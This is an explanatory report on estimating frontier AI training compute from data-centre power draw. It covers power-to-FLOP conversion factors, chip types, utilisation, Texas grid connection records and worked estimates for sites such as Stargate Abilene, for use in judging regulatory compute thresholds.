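# Data-centre power draw as a proxy for frontier AI training compute

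## Training compute and the case for tracking it by electricity

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Some laws and treaty proposals place duties on a developer once that number passes a threshold, but usually only the developer knows the number. Electricity use may offer an indirect measure, because the computers that train the largest models draw as much power as a city, and people outside the company can estimate how much. Whether such an estimate can replace the count of operations depends a good deal on what a regulator wants to know.

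### Operations, power and energy

A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During a training run, a program feeds the model text, compares its prediction of each next word with the actual word, and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions slightly. Each step consists of additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers, which have a movable decimal point. FLOP is the number of these floating-point operations. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts a recent training run for a frontier model, one of the most advanced, at about 10²⁶ FLOP. If everyone on Earth did one calculation a second, the run would take about 400 million years.

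FLOP/s is a speed, measured in operations per second. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, reports in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that OpenAI probably trained GPT-4, its 2023 model, on 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, each capable of about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Together those chips could reach about 7.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Multiplying a speed by the length of a training run in seconds gives the total number of operations.

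Electricity is also measured as both a rate and a total. Power, in watts, is the rate at which equipment uses energy. Energy, in joules or watt-hours, is the total amount used. One watt for one second is a joule, and one watt for an hour is a watt-hour, or 3,600 joules. Seattle uses around 9 million megawatt-hours a year. Dividing that by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average power of about one gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW).

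Power therefore corresponds to FLOP/s, and energy to FLOP. The distinction matters because the legal thresholds mostly concern total FLOP. A run that draws 100 MW for 50 days uses 120,000 megawatt-hours. If it continues for 100 days on the same chips, it uses 240,000 megawatt-hours and performs twice as many operations. An observer who knows only that the site draws 100 MW cannot tell which of these runs took place.

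### Why governments count operations

Testing is the best way for a regulator to learn what a model can do, but it requires a finished model. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives this as the main reason for setting limits in FLOP. MIRI wants an international halt to superintelligence development and argues that a dangerous system may be impossible to contain once it exists. A developer can calculate the number of operations in a planned training run before starting it.

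*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives more reasons to base thresholds on compute. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. Training cost also rises with compute, so a threshold affects only the best-funded developers. Outside experts, or the firms that rent out computers, might be able to check how much compute a developer used without seeing its trade secrets.

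The same study explains that the link between compute and capability has weakened. Newer models gain ability by computing for longer when they answer a question, which happens after training. Developers also use existing models to generate training data, and that compute is hard to assign to any one model. Better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations, and MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold a year. Erben and colleagues still think compute is the best measure available before a model's release. They recommend using it to identify the ten to twenty most advanced models at any given time, and advise against tying it to a fixed level of ability.

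The best-known rule of this kind is in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers estimate this figure themselves. Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models* explains that a provider may base the estimate on its chip use or the model's architecture, but must document the method, stay within a 30% margin of error, and notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of reaching the threshold. According to its guidelines (European Commission, 2025), the Commission can request information, evaluate a model, demand its recall, and, from August 2026, fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore punish false reporting, but it has no means of its own to measure training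 compute.

Erben and colleagues discuss several possible checks. An authority could compare a developer's chip-based figure with its architecture-based figure, but both come from the developer's records. It could protect whistleblowers, which works if an insider is willing to speak. It could also monitor large clusters of chips, which would give an outsider something to observe.

Three indicators are open to such an outsider:

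- Facility power is the electricity that a whole data centre uses, including cooling and electrical losses.
- Chip shipments are the AI chips that manufacturers deliver to customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put the total at roughly 15 million H100-equivalents by late 2025. The unit expresses any mix of chips as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.
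- Cluster counts record how many sets of chips exist with networking close enough to work on one job, and how large each set is. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a database of over 500 such clusters and supercomputers.

### The argument for power

The case for using power rests on five premises.

1. Frontier training needs a great deal of power.
2. Outsiders can observe that power.
3. Power converts into operations with a known error.
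4. Observers can assign a site's operations to particular training runs.
5. Regulators can set a threshold at which the remaining error is tolerable.

A regulator can use a power figure to establish that a given training run has crossed a given threshold only if all five assumptions hold. Weaker conclusions need fewer of them, so the proxy is useful even if some turn out to be false.

Every operation on a chip uses energy, so a developer who keeps the number of operations secret still has to buy the electricity. In a white paper with the power-industry research institute EPRI, Epoch AI found that the largest training runs had passed 100 MW and that this figure had grown 2.2-fold a year. That growth rate can be roughly reconstructed from three trends. Frontier training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, the leading chips have become 40% more energy-efficient each year, and runs have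 lengthened by 26% to 50% a year, which spreads the work over more days. Dividing 4.5 by 1.4 for the chips and by 1.4 again for the longer runs gives 2.3. Epoch AI and EPRI expect the largest runs to draw 4 to 16 GW by 2030, though Epoch AI did not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much.

Power demand on this scale is hard to hide. A standard rack of recent Nvidia chips uses over 100 kilowatts, around ten times as much as a typical rack in a data centre that does other work. All of that power turns into heat, which the operator has to expel outdoors with chillers large enough to appear in satellite images. Building a gigawatt site also takes thousands of workers from many firms; OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had about 3,000 in July 2025. Epoch AI concludes that a project of this size is much harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project, to which such projects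 are often compared.

Much of the paperwork needed to track data centres' electricity use already exists. Large sites need permits, and utilities meter their big customers in order to bill them. The readings are seldom public, but a government that wanted them would not need a new way to measure power use. Some operators generate power on site, "behind the meter", where the grid operator's meter does not record it. This power is harder to track, but gas turbines still leave evidence because they need air permits and produce exhaust. Ostrovsky describes a 2025 analysis by University of Tennessee researchers for *TIME*, which found that nitrogen dioxide spiked in Memphis neighbourhoods near the data centre Colossus 1 after Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, put turbines there.

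Developers have also begun stating their own capacity in gigawatts. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), put the company's compute at 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025. She compared these figures with annual recurring revenue of $2 billion, $6 billion and more than $20 billion, and argued that the two track each other. A company that measures its own growth in gigawatts would find it hard to argue that the unit is meaningless when a regulator uses it.

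Friar does not say whether her figures are for IT power (what the servers, storage and networking use) or facility power, or whether they are year-end levels or averages. She also gives no split between training models and serving customers. Her figures probably understate the growth in operations, too. If the energy efficiency of OpenAI's chips improved by the 40% a year that Epoch AI found for leading chips, a threefold rise in gigawatts meant a more than fourfold rise in operations per second. Records for single sites show a similar gap. By Epoch AI's count, the record for power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity every seven. Those rates are 2.3-fold and 3.3-fold a year, again a ratio of about 1.4.

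The largest sites have passed a gigawatt. The table gives estimates from Epoch AI's database of data centres as of November 2026, with the companies it lists as users.

| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 | OpenAI |
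| Meta Prometheus | 676 | 770,000 | Meta |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | 769,000 | OpenAI, Microsoft |

For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Capacity figures for data centres go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), dated 6 November, still listed Colossus 2 at about 946 MW and ranked New Carlisle first. The figures are also estimates of capacity, which can differ from what a site draws on a given day. Epoch AI expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

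### Where the argument comes under strain

Amazon's New Carlisle data centre, one of the two largest AI sites in the world, is hard to assess from satellite images alone. Like many other Amazon data centres, it has no external cooling infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026), so it lacks the chillers that usually help identify such sites. To find the site and estimate its size, Epoch AI had to use regulatory filings, chip efficiency and third-party reporting as well as images.

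The same site shows why it is hard to convert power into operations. It has 213 MW more IT power than Abilene but about 200,000 fewer H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI believes that it runs Amazon's Trainium2 chips, while Abilene has recent Nvidia ones. A mistake about the chips can therefore make the compute estimate wrong even when the power estimate is good. *AI data centers updates*, Epoch AI's log of changes to the database, contains an example. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI changed its view of which chips Huawei's site in Wuhu, China, contains. Its estimate of the site's computing capacity fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, while its estimate of power fell only from 199 to 197 MW.

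Tying operations to one run is harder still. Three companies use Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), and the site's total draw does not show how they divide the power. Even a site with a single user may be training one model, testing ideas for another and running a finished model to answer customers' questions (inference). In its white paper with EPRI, Epoch AI estimated that AI power was split roughly equally among training, experiments and inference. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, sees the physical footprint of large training runs, which only sizeable organisations can undertake, as a reason to think that governments could enforce rules on them. Harmful and beneficial training need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data, so he proposes having the chips log traces of their work for inspectors to examine, rather than checking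 compliance from outside the building.

### Three uses, three standards of accuracy

How much these difficulties matter depends on what the estimate is for. Finding large sites is the least demanding use, because an inspector who wants a list of places to visit can tolerate a factor-of-two error and does not need to know in advance what runs there. Smaller sites are harder to detect. MIRI observes that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000. At about 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt, the ratio at Abilene and Fairwater Atlanta, the 100,000-chip cluster would need over 80 MW of IT power and the 1,000-chip cluster less than 1 MW. Epoch AI generally tracks sites planned for roughly 100 MW or more and warns that smaller ones are harder to find. Power draw is therefore a fair way to detect sites for rules aimed at the frontier, but a poor one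 for a limit as low as the 10²⁴ FLOP that MIRI proposes.

Estimating the total capacity of a company or country requires more precision, but some of the errors cancel. If an analyst added up twenty sites of equal size, and each estimate carried Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 independently of the others, the total would be accurate to about 8% at the same 80% confidence. Real errors are not independent, because many of the estimates rely on the same model of cooling equipment, and a flaw in it would bias them all in the same direction. Missing sites are a bigger problem. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the 86 sites then in its explorer held 44% of the world's AI compute, and by November the explorer had 99 sites with a total of 15.7 GW of IT power. To get a world total, analysts have to estimate the rest from other evidence, such as chip shipments.

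Compute thresholds seem to require measuring individual training runs, the use for which power draw is least reliable. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of the full Abilene site at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. At that rate, the whole site would perform 10²⁵ operations, the European threshold, in 83 minutes. Real runs reach only part of the peak rate, but even at a third of it the site would need little more than four hours. An 800 MW draw therefore shows that a site's users could cross the threshold in an afternoon, but gives almost no indication of whether they did. To determine that, an outsider would need to know which chips were used for the run, for how long, and at what share of their peak speed. Providers that report their own figures to the Commission have this information, and even they are allowed a 30% error.

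## Converting megawatts into chips and operations

The European Commission's formula for training compute is C = N · L · H · U, where N is the number of chips, L is the training time in seconds, H is each chip's maximum speed, and U is the share of that speed the run achieved. A developer reporting to the Commission can get all four numbers from its own records. An outsider who knows a site's power and has a good guess about which chips it contains can estimate N and H, but not L or U.

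Epoch AI publishes the formulas it uses to get from power to chips. With the Commission's formula added at the end, the whole conversion has four steps:

1. IT power = facility power ÷ peak PUE
2. Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)
3. Peak capacity in FLOP/s = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip
4. Training compute in FLOP = peak capacity × utilisation × length of the run in seconds

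An analyst who already has a figure for IT power, for example from a company statement or a count of the site's cooling units, can skip the first step.

### From the whole site to a single chip

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is normally the energy a whole facility uses over a period such as a year, divided by the energy its IT equipment uses. The conversion needs the same ratio for capacities, which is the most power the site can draw divided by the most its IT equipment can draw. Epoch AI calls this peak PUE and expects it to be slightly higher than the ordinary ratio, because cooling equipment draws the most power on hot summer days. Its default is 1.2 for hyperscalers (companies such as Google and Amazon that run the largest cloud data centres) and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has evidence about a particular site, such as the cooling method. Air cooling tends to need a higher ratio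 than evaporative cooling.

The 1.4 ratio is an average of two published figures, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of data-centre power. The Uptime Institute, an industry body, reports 1.44 for sites above 30 MW, and the research firm SemiAnalysis uses 1.35 for AI sites with several types of Nvidia chip. The default may be too low, because the Uptime figure is an average over time and the peak ratio at the same sites should be higher. But the Uptime figure also covers data centres of every kind, and specialised AI sites appear to waste less power, so the default may instead be too high. For its older database of GPU clusters, Epoch AI relied on a 2024 report on US data centres that put the average PUE of AI facilities at 1.14. A site with 140 MW of capacity would have 100 MW of IT power at a ratio of 1.4 and 123 MW at 1.14.

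AI chips use only part of the IT equipment's power. The servers that hold them also contain ordinary processors, memory and networking cards. Server overhead is the server's total power divided by the power of its AI chips. Nvidia gives a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts for the DGX H100, a server with eight H100 chips, or 1,275 watts per chip. Each chip has a thermal design power, or maximum rated power, of 700 watts, so the overhead is 1.82.

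Nvidia's more recent GB200 NVL72 is a rack-sized server with 72 B200 chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts its power at 1,833 watts per chip, of which the chip itself accounts for 1,200 watts according to SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*. The server's total power is therefore only 1.53 times the power of its chips. This ratio is lower than the H100's because the chip draws far more power, while the equipment around it draws only slightly more (633 watts per chip, compared with 575). An analyst who applied the H100's ratio to a site full of B200s would undercount the chips by about 16%.

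IT overhead covers IT equipment outside the AI servers, such as storage, management computers and the switches that connect servers. Epoch AI sets it at 1.14 for all chip types, based on Nvidia's reference design for a GB200 cluster and conversations with experts. This is one of the weaker estimates in the conversion, and Epoch AI gives it a 90% range of about 1.00 to 1.35. For chips that Nvidia does not make, Epoch AI replaces both overheads with a single factor of 1.74, also derived from the GB200. This assumes that Google's and Amazon's servers divide their power in the same proportions as Nvidia's.

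Multiplying 1.53 by 1.14 and by the peak PUE of 1.4 gives 2.44, the ratio of total peak power to AI chip power. If a data centre of GB200 servers draws 100 MW at its peak, about 41 MW goes to the AI chips, 30 MW to the rest of the IT equipment, and 29 MW to cooling and electrical losses.

Other published multipliers differ from these and are easy to mix up. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the older cluster database, gives a single factor of 2.03 for all the IT equipment around an H100, close to the 2.08 from multiplying 1.82 by 1.14. But Epoch AI now gives 1.82 in the documentation for the same database and describes it as including network switches and storage. Since 1.82 is exactly the ratio for the DGX server alone, it probably leaves out the equipment between servers. Using 1.82 alone in the conversion would give 14% more chips for the same power.

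### A worked example: 100 MW of H100s

Suppose a site has 100 MW of IT power, all of it for DGX H100 servers and their networking equipment. At the default ratios, its facility power would be 120 MW if a hyperscaler runs it and 140 MW if another operator does. An AI developer uses all the chips to train one model, with 16-bit arithmetic and at 40% of their peak speed.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
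|---|---|---|
| Server power per chip | 10,200 W ÷ 8 | 1,275 W |
| IT power per chip | 1,275 W × 1.14 | 1,453.5 W |
| Number of chips | 100 million W ÷ 1,453.5 W | about 68,800 |
| Peak capacity | 68,800 × 9.895 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 6.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |
| Speed achieved | 40% of peak capacity | 2.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |
| Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ ÷ (2.7 × 10¹⁹) | about 43 days |
| Training compute after 90 days | 2.7 × 10¹⁹ × 7.8 million seconds | 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

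The run would pass the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP a little over four days after it started.

The peak speed in the fourth row depends on the number format and on whether the chip uses sparsity, a technique that skips some multiplications by zero. Nvidia's product page lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 3,958 trillion with 8-bit numbers, and both figures assume sparsity. As far as Epoch AI knows, frontier training runs do not use it, so the listed speeds have to be halved, to about 989.5 and 1,979 trillion. This makes 1,979 trillion both the advertised 16-bit speed and the 8-bit speed without sparsity. Someone who used the largest figure on the page for a 16-bit run would overstate the compute fourfold.

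Epoch AI also believes most frontier runs now use 8-bit numbers. If the developer in the example did so and still achieved 40% of the higher 8-bit peak, it would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 21 days. The European Commission counts operations equally whatever their precision, so the 8-bit run would reach a legal threshold in half the time, and with about half the electricity if the chips drew the same power.

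The 40% is an assumption, the midpoint of the 30% to 50% that Epoch AI gives as typical for large training runs. Utilisation is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The European Commission assumes 50% in its illustration of a language model with a billion parameters, whose developer reported 370,000 hours of H100 use. At 989 trillion FLOP/s, that comes to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The 100 MW site in the example would supply those chip-hours in less than five and a half hours.

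The number of chips can be checked against an estimate by SemiAnalysis, which puts the IT power of a cluster of 100,000 H100s at about 150 MW. Epoch AI's factors give 145 MW. Both calculations use 1,275 watts per chip for the server, so the comparison tests only the allowance for the equipment between servers. SemiAnalysis also expects such a cluster to perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days of 8-bit training. That implies a utilisation of 35%, slightly below the value in the example.

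### H100-equivalents

Epoch AI expresses a site's capacity in H100-equivalents by dividing the site's peak 8-bit speed by that of one H100, 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A B200 in a GB200 server counts as 2.53 H100s. Amazon's Trainium2, with a peak of 1.299 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, counts as 0.66.

With the IT power per chip from Epoch AI's documentation, the same calculation gives about 690 H100-equivalents per megawatt for H100s, 750 for Trainium2s, and 1,210 for B200s in GB200 servers.

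To convert H100-equivalents back into operations, an analyst multiplies by 1.979 × 10¹⁵, then by utilisation and time, as before. This speed assumes 8-bit arithmetic, so the analyst has to halve it for a 16-bit run on H100s, and the unit does not indicate that this correction is needed. The unit also reflects only peak speed, so two sites with equal H100-equivalents may achieve quite different shares of that peak.

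### When the owner does not name its chips

Companies often don't disclose which chips a data centre uses. Epoch AI then infers the type from the chips the owner was buying shortly before the site opened, allowing three months between a chip's sale and its first use. For a Google data centre that started operating in the first quarter of 2026, it assumes a mixture of two generations of Google's own chips, the TPUv6e and TPUv7. For a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025, it assumes Nvidia B200s.

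The purchase records are themselves estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* describes a database that divides the total sales of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei chips among the main owners. Epoch AI bases the split on chip makers' disclosures and comments on earnings, analysts' estimates, and media reports of large purchases. It relies heavily on analysts' work that is free to read, and warns that its figures cannot replace proprietary research.

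An analyst using purchase records to estimate which chips a site contains needs the records of the chips' owner, which may not be the company that uses them. OpenAI uses the Stargate site in Abilene, but Oracle owns the chips there, so the analyst would look up Oracle's purchases. Even accurate records cover all of an owner's chips and don't show which ones are at a particular site. A company that bought two types in the same quarter could have put all of one type into a single building.

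Using ownership data to infer which chips a site contains can also be circular, because some of that data comes from studying the same sites. Epoch AI worked out which chips xAI owns from research on xAI's data centres, and did the same for part of its Amazon figures. It therefore infers a site's chips only from ownership data that has an independent basis. The method doesn't work for xAI's sites, so an analyst needs direct evidence such as Elon Musk's posts about the two Colossus sites.

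The assumed delay between a chip's sale and its use matters most when a new generation arrives. Nvidia started selling its Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, around the end of 2024. A site that opened in the spring of 2025 could plausibly contain either Blackwell chips or the older H100s. With 100 MW of IT power, it would have about 121,000 H100-equivalents if it used Blackwell chips and 69,000 if it used H100s. In its study of the computing available to AI developers, Epoch AI varied the delay from half a quarter to two quarters. For OpenAI, this change alone moved the estimate of computing capacity per megawatt between 0.83 and 1.16 times its central value.

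### Working back from a chip count

If a company discloses the type and number of its chips, an analyst can calculate the site's peak computing capacity by multiplying the number of chips by the speed on the chip's data sheet. This calculation doesn't depend on PUE, server overhead or IT overhead. To get a chip count from a power figure, the analyst has to divide by all three and guess the type of chip. Epoch AI considers chip counts a better basis than cooling equipment even for estimating IT power, though they are harder to obtain.

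Even a disclosed chip count can be ambiguous. Nvidia's GB200 is a "superchip" that contains two B200 chips, and the GB200 NVL72 server holds 36 superchips, or 72 B200s. "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" could therefore in principle mean 50,000 or 100,000 B200s. In Epoch AI's experience, people in the industry usually mean 50,000, and it compares sources to check.

Stargate Abilene is a good test of this conversion because both chip and power figures are available. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* assigns about 50,000 GB200 chips to the first building. At 1,833 watts of server power per chip and an IT overhead factor of 1.14, they should need 104.5 MW. Crusoe, the site's developer, had reported 103 MW of IT power per building. In September 2026 an Oracle executive said that six buildings totalling 618 MW were ready, or 103 MW each.

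The peak PUE also seems to fit. Epoch AI collected six estimates of each building's facility power, from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Dividing by 103 MW gives a ratio of 1.43, close to the default of 1.4. Some of the six estimates came from Epoch AI's own models, which weakens this evidence. Abilene is also an easy test of the conversion because the overheads come from the specifications of GB200 servers, which the first building contains. A match there does little to show that the same overheads suit Google's or Amazon's equipment.

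Epoch AI has also applied the calculation to the whole world. It multiplied the number of AI chips that the main manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 by each type's rated power, and then by 2.5 to account for everything else in a data centre. The result was about 30 GW, roughly the peak demand of New York State. The factor of 2.5 is rounded up from 2.44, the figure for GB200 servers. It would be 2.9 for H100s outside the hyperscalers and 2.1 for B200s at a hyperscaler, so the accuracy of the total depends on how far the underestimates and overestimates cancel.

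OpenAI's disclosed capacity in gigawatts can be checked against its spending. OpenAI gave a figure of 1.9 GW for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks it 90% likely that this means IT power. Epoch assumed that OpenAI's chips matched Nvidia's sales mix each year, divided the capacity by the IT power per chip of each type, and estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Its second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud computing spending of $16.3 billion and the hourly price of renting chips, was 1.64 million.

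The two estimates for the end of 2024 agreed less closely, with 384,000 H100-equivalents from power and 506,000 from spending. Epoch AI trusts the power estimate more, because the spending figures are annual totals and it had to guess how fast spending rose within the year to get a figure for December. The power estimate still has an error of more than a quarter in either direction, even though the company has announced its power capacity and uses mostly one manufacturer's chips.

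### The inputs that change the answer most

The table shows how much each input could change the estimate for a site of known facility power, with the others held fixed. The ranges for IT overhead and utilisation come from Epoch AI. For each of the other inputs, the table uses two values that an outsider might have to choose between.

| Input | Low and high values | Ratio between the resulting estimates |
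|---|---|---|
| Peak PUE | 1.2 or 1.4 | 1.17 |
| IT overhead | 1.00 to 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Utilisation | 30% to 50% | 1.67 |
| Chip type | H100 or B200 | 1.76 |
| Number format | 16-bit or 8-bit | 2 |

The estimate is about nine times as large with every input at the end of its range that raises the result as with every input at the opposite end. Such an extreme combination is unlikely, but the table shows where better information would help. Knowing only the chip type and number format would narrow the ninefold range to 2.6-fold. Knowing the site's exact PUE alone would narrow it to about eightfold.

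The chip type matters less if the possible chips are about equally efficient. Anthropic, for example, uses Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips. When Epoch AI raised the assumed share of the company's power going to Amazon's Trainium2 from 20% to 80%, its estimate of Anthropic's computing capacity at the end of 2025 fell by only 15%, from 1.3 million H100-equivalents to 1.11 million.

The table leaves out the length of the run, which changes training compute in direct proportion. The conversion uses maximum ratings for servers and chips, so it has to start from a maximum power figure too. Equipment seldom runs at its full rating for long, so an analyst who started from average metered power would count too few chips.

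## Nameplate, contracted and actual power draw

Estimating how many chips a site has requires its maximum power, but published figures often measure something else. "A one-gigawatt data centre" can refer to at least six different quantities. A rating, for example, is the power equipment could use, and draw is the power it actually uses, but even official documents use the terms interchangeably. *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, describes hyperscale sites as having a large "electric power rating, sometimes referred to as power draw".

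| Figure | What it measures | Who holds it | Error if taken as a measure of installed computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection request | Power that a developer has asked for | Utility, grid operator | Far too high, because many projects never go ahead |
| Contracted capacity | Power that a utility has agreed to supply | Utility, customer | Too high while the site is filling up, and often afterwards |
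| Backup-generator capacity | Combined rating of the emergency generators | Site operator, air-quality regulator | Too high or too low |
| Design capacity | Most power that the finished site can deliver to its equipment | Developer | Too high until every building has its chips; too low if the operator fits extra ones |
| Peak draw | Highest metered power | Utility, site operator | Somewhat too low |
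| Average draw | Energy used over a period, divided by its length | Utility, site operator | Too low |

Nameplate, contracted and actual power figures may each refer to IT power or to facility power. Confusing the two adds a further 1.2- to 1.4-fold error at typical overheads.

### Requests and contracts in Texas

Texas has unusually detailed public records of large electricity customers. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, tracks "large loads" of 75 MW or more. Most of the growth comes from data centres, but the category also includes factories and other industry. In its April 2026 monthly report, ERCOT (2026) counted requests for 445.8 GW by 2033. Only 5.9 GW was in operation, and another 3.2 GW had permission to start. Developers had submitted no engineering studies for 321 GW of the total.

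Requesting power costs little compared with building a data centre, so a developer who hasn't chosen a location can ask several utilities to supply the same project. The total then counts the same future chips several times. ERCOT sorts its queue by progress through the studies, so the total doesn't show how many requests are duplicates. Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues examined 40 of 244 connection requests from data-centre developers for *Predicting the Unpredictable*, a forecast by the consultancy DNV and ERCOT, and concluded that these 40 included most of the viable projects. This suggests that most requests are weak, whether or not they are duplicates.

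Forecasts that rely on such requests have the same problem. In April 2026, ERCOT's standard method produced a forecast of about 368 GW for 2032. ERCOT (2026) acknowledged that few stakeholders thought this credible for planning, and the whole grid's peak that May was only 77.8 GW. The forecast for the coming summer was also too high, at about 112 GW, while ERCOT itself expected a peak of 90.5 to 98 GW, according to the trade publication Utility Dive.

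ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) offered the state regulator two ways to adjust its load forecast. ERCOT could discount requests by the share of earlier computing projects that had started as expected, or it could use Batch Zero, its first joint study of large loads, which admits only projects that have reached a certain stage. The regulator chose Batch Zero. In *ERCOT Update*, ERCOT's chief executive, Vegas (2026), told legislators that 205 GW of requests qualified for it in late July. Another 274 GW had no qualifying study, and 20 GW lacked a model of how the site would behave on the grid.

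Even the 205 GW is more than twice the peak ERCOT expected that summer. In its August presentation, *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026), ERCOT recommended delaying the new forecast until it had settled which projects were mature enough to count in full. PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, also drafted a standard for what share of large requests to count, according to RTO Insider's *PJM Proposes Changes to Large Load Forecasting*.

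A signed contract is better evidence than a request. Some Texas projects have only an "officer letter", in which a utility executive attests that the customer is coming. Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel (2025), in *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes*, examined how past projects of both kinds turned out. Data centres due to start between 2022 and 2024 drew 49.8% of the power requested. For officer-letter projects of all types due in 2024, 55.4% of the load was in service by February 2025. New large loads started about 220 days late on average.

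ERCOT multiplies the two percentages, so its *2025 RTP Load Update* (2025) counts a 100 MW data centre with only an officer letter as 27.6 MW. The update counts contracted load at 100%, presumably because the grid has to be able to deliver whatever a utility has promised. Someone estimating the number of chips has no such reason to ignore the gap between contracted and actual draw.

The 49.8% seems to come from meter readings that Butler (2025) presented in *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations*. By February 2025, operating data centres with 2,805 MW of approved capacity had drawn at most 1,397 MW. (Butler's slide gives the highest utilisation as 50.20%, which looks like the unused share.) These readings predate the first AI chips at Abilene. They also don't show how much of the gap came from empty halls, from servers running below their ratings, and from margin the owners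 never meant to use.

Rosenberg and colleagues used meter readings from 54 Texas data centres, covering one to almost six years. A site's peak draw seldom reached its authorised capacity or the capacity that its owner or the press had publicised. Average draw was 20% of the approved connection in the first 1,000 days and rose to 30% by 2,000 days. An AI site would probably use a larger share, because the sample includes cryptocurrency miners, who, as Butler describes, cut their consumption sharply when grid demand is high.

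ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) counts each operating project at the highest load it has ever drawn. The 5.9 GW of operating load is therefore a sum of peaks from different days, and the sites may never have drawn that much at once.

### Backup generators

Data centres usually need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Owners often install enough generators to run the whole site at its peak, so their total capacity can be a good guide to facility power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power, and increasingly so at the largest AI sites. One plausible reason is that a training run can restart from a saved copy after an outage, so it needs backup power less than a bank's servers do. A permit may also list generators that the owner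 never installed.

The House committee text of Senate Bill 6, which the Texas Legislature considered in 2025, requires large customers to tell their utility about on-site backup generation, and the utility to tell ERCOT, the state's grid operator. It covers only generators that can together serve at least half of the site's demand, so it would miss sites with less backup, where generator capacity most understates the site's power.

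### Six estimates for Stargate Abilene

*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) defines a facility's capacity as the maximum load its electrical infrastructure can deliver, including cooling and losses. The developer knows this figure, but outsiders often have to infer it from visible equipment or partial disclosures, and their estimates can disagree even at a well-documented site. Epoch AI's six estimates of facility power for each building at Stargate Abilene range from 139 to 190 MW. Some come from direct reports of power capacity and others from Epoch AI's models of cooling equipment and chips.

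Readers can make similar estimates from public figures. Converge Digest's *1.2GW AI Campus in Abilene Moves to Phase Two* gives the developer's totals for the campus and its first phase, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* cites the developer's disclosure of 50,000 Blackwell chips per building. The calculations below are reconstructions, not Epoch AI's own six, and use a peak PUE of 1.4 where needed.

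| Starting figure | Calculation | Facility power per building |
|---|---|---|
| Whole campus, 1.2 GW | 1,200 MW ÷ 8 buildings | 150 MW |
| Two substations, 200 MW and 1 GW | 1,200 MW ÷ 8 buildings | 150 MW |
| 50,000 chips | 104.5 MW of IT power × 1.4 | 146 MW |
| Developer's IT power | 103 MW × 1.4 | 144 MW |
| First phase, "200+ megawatt" | 200 MW ÷ 2 buildings | 100 MW or more |

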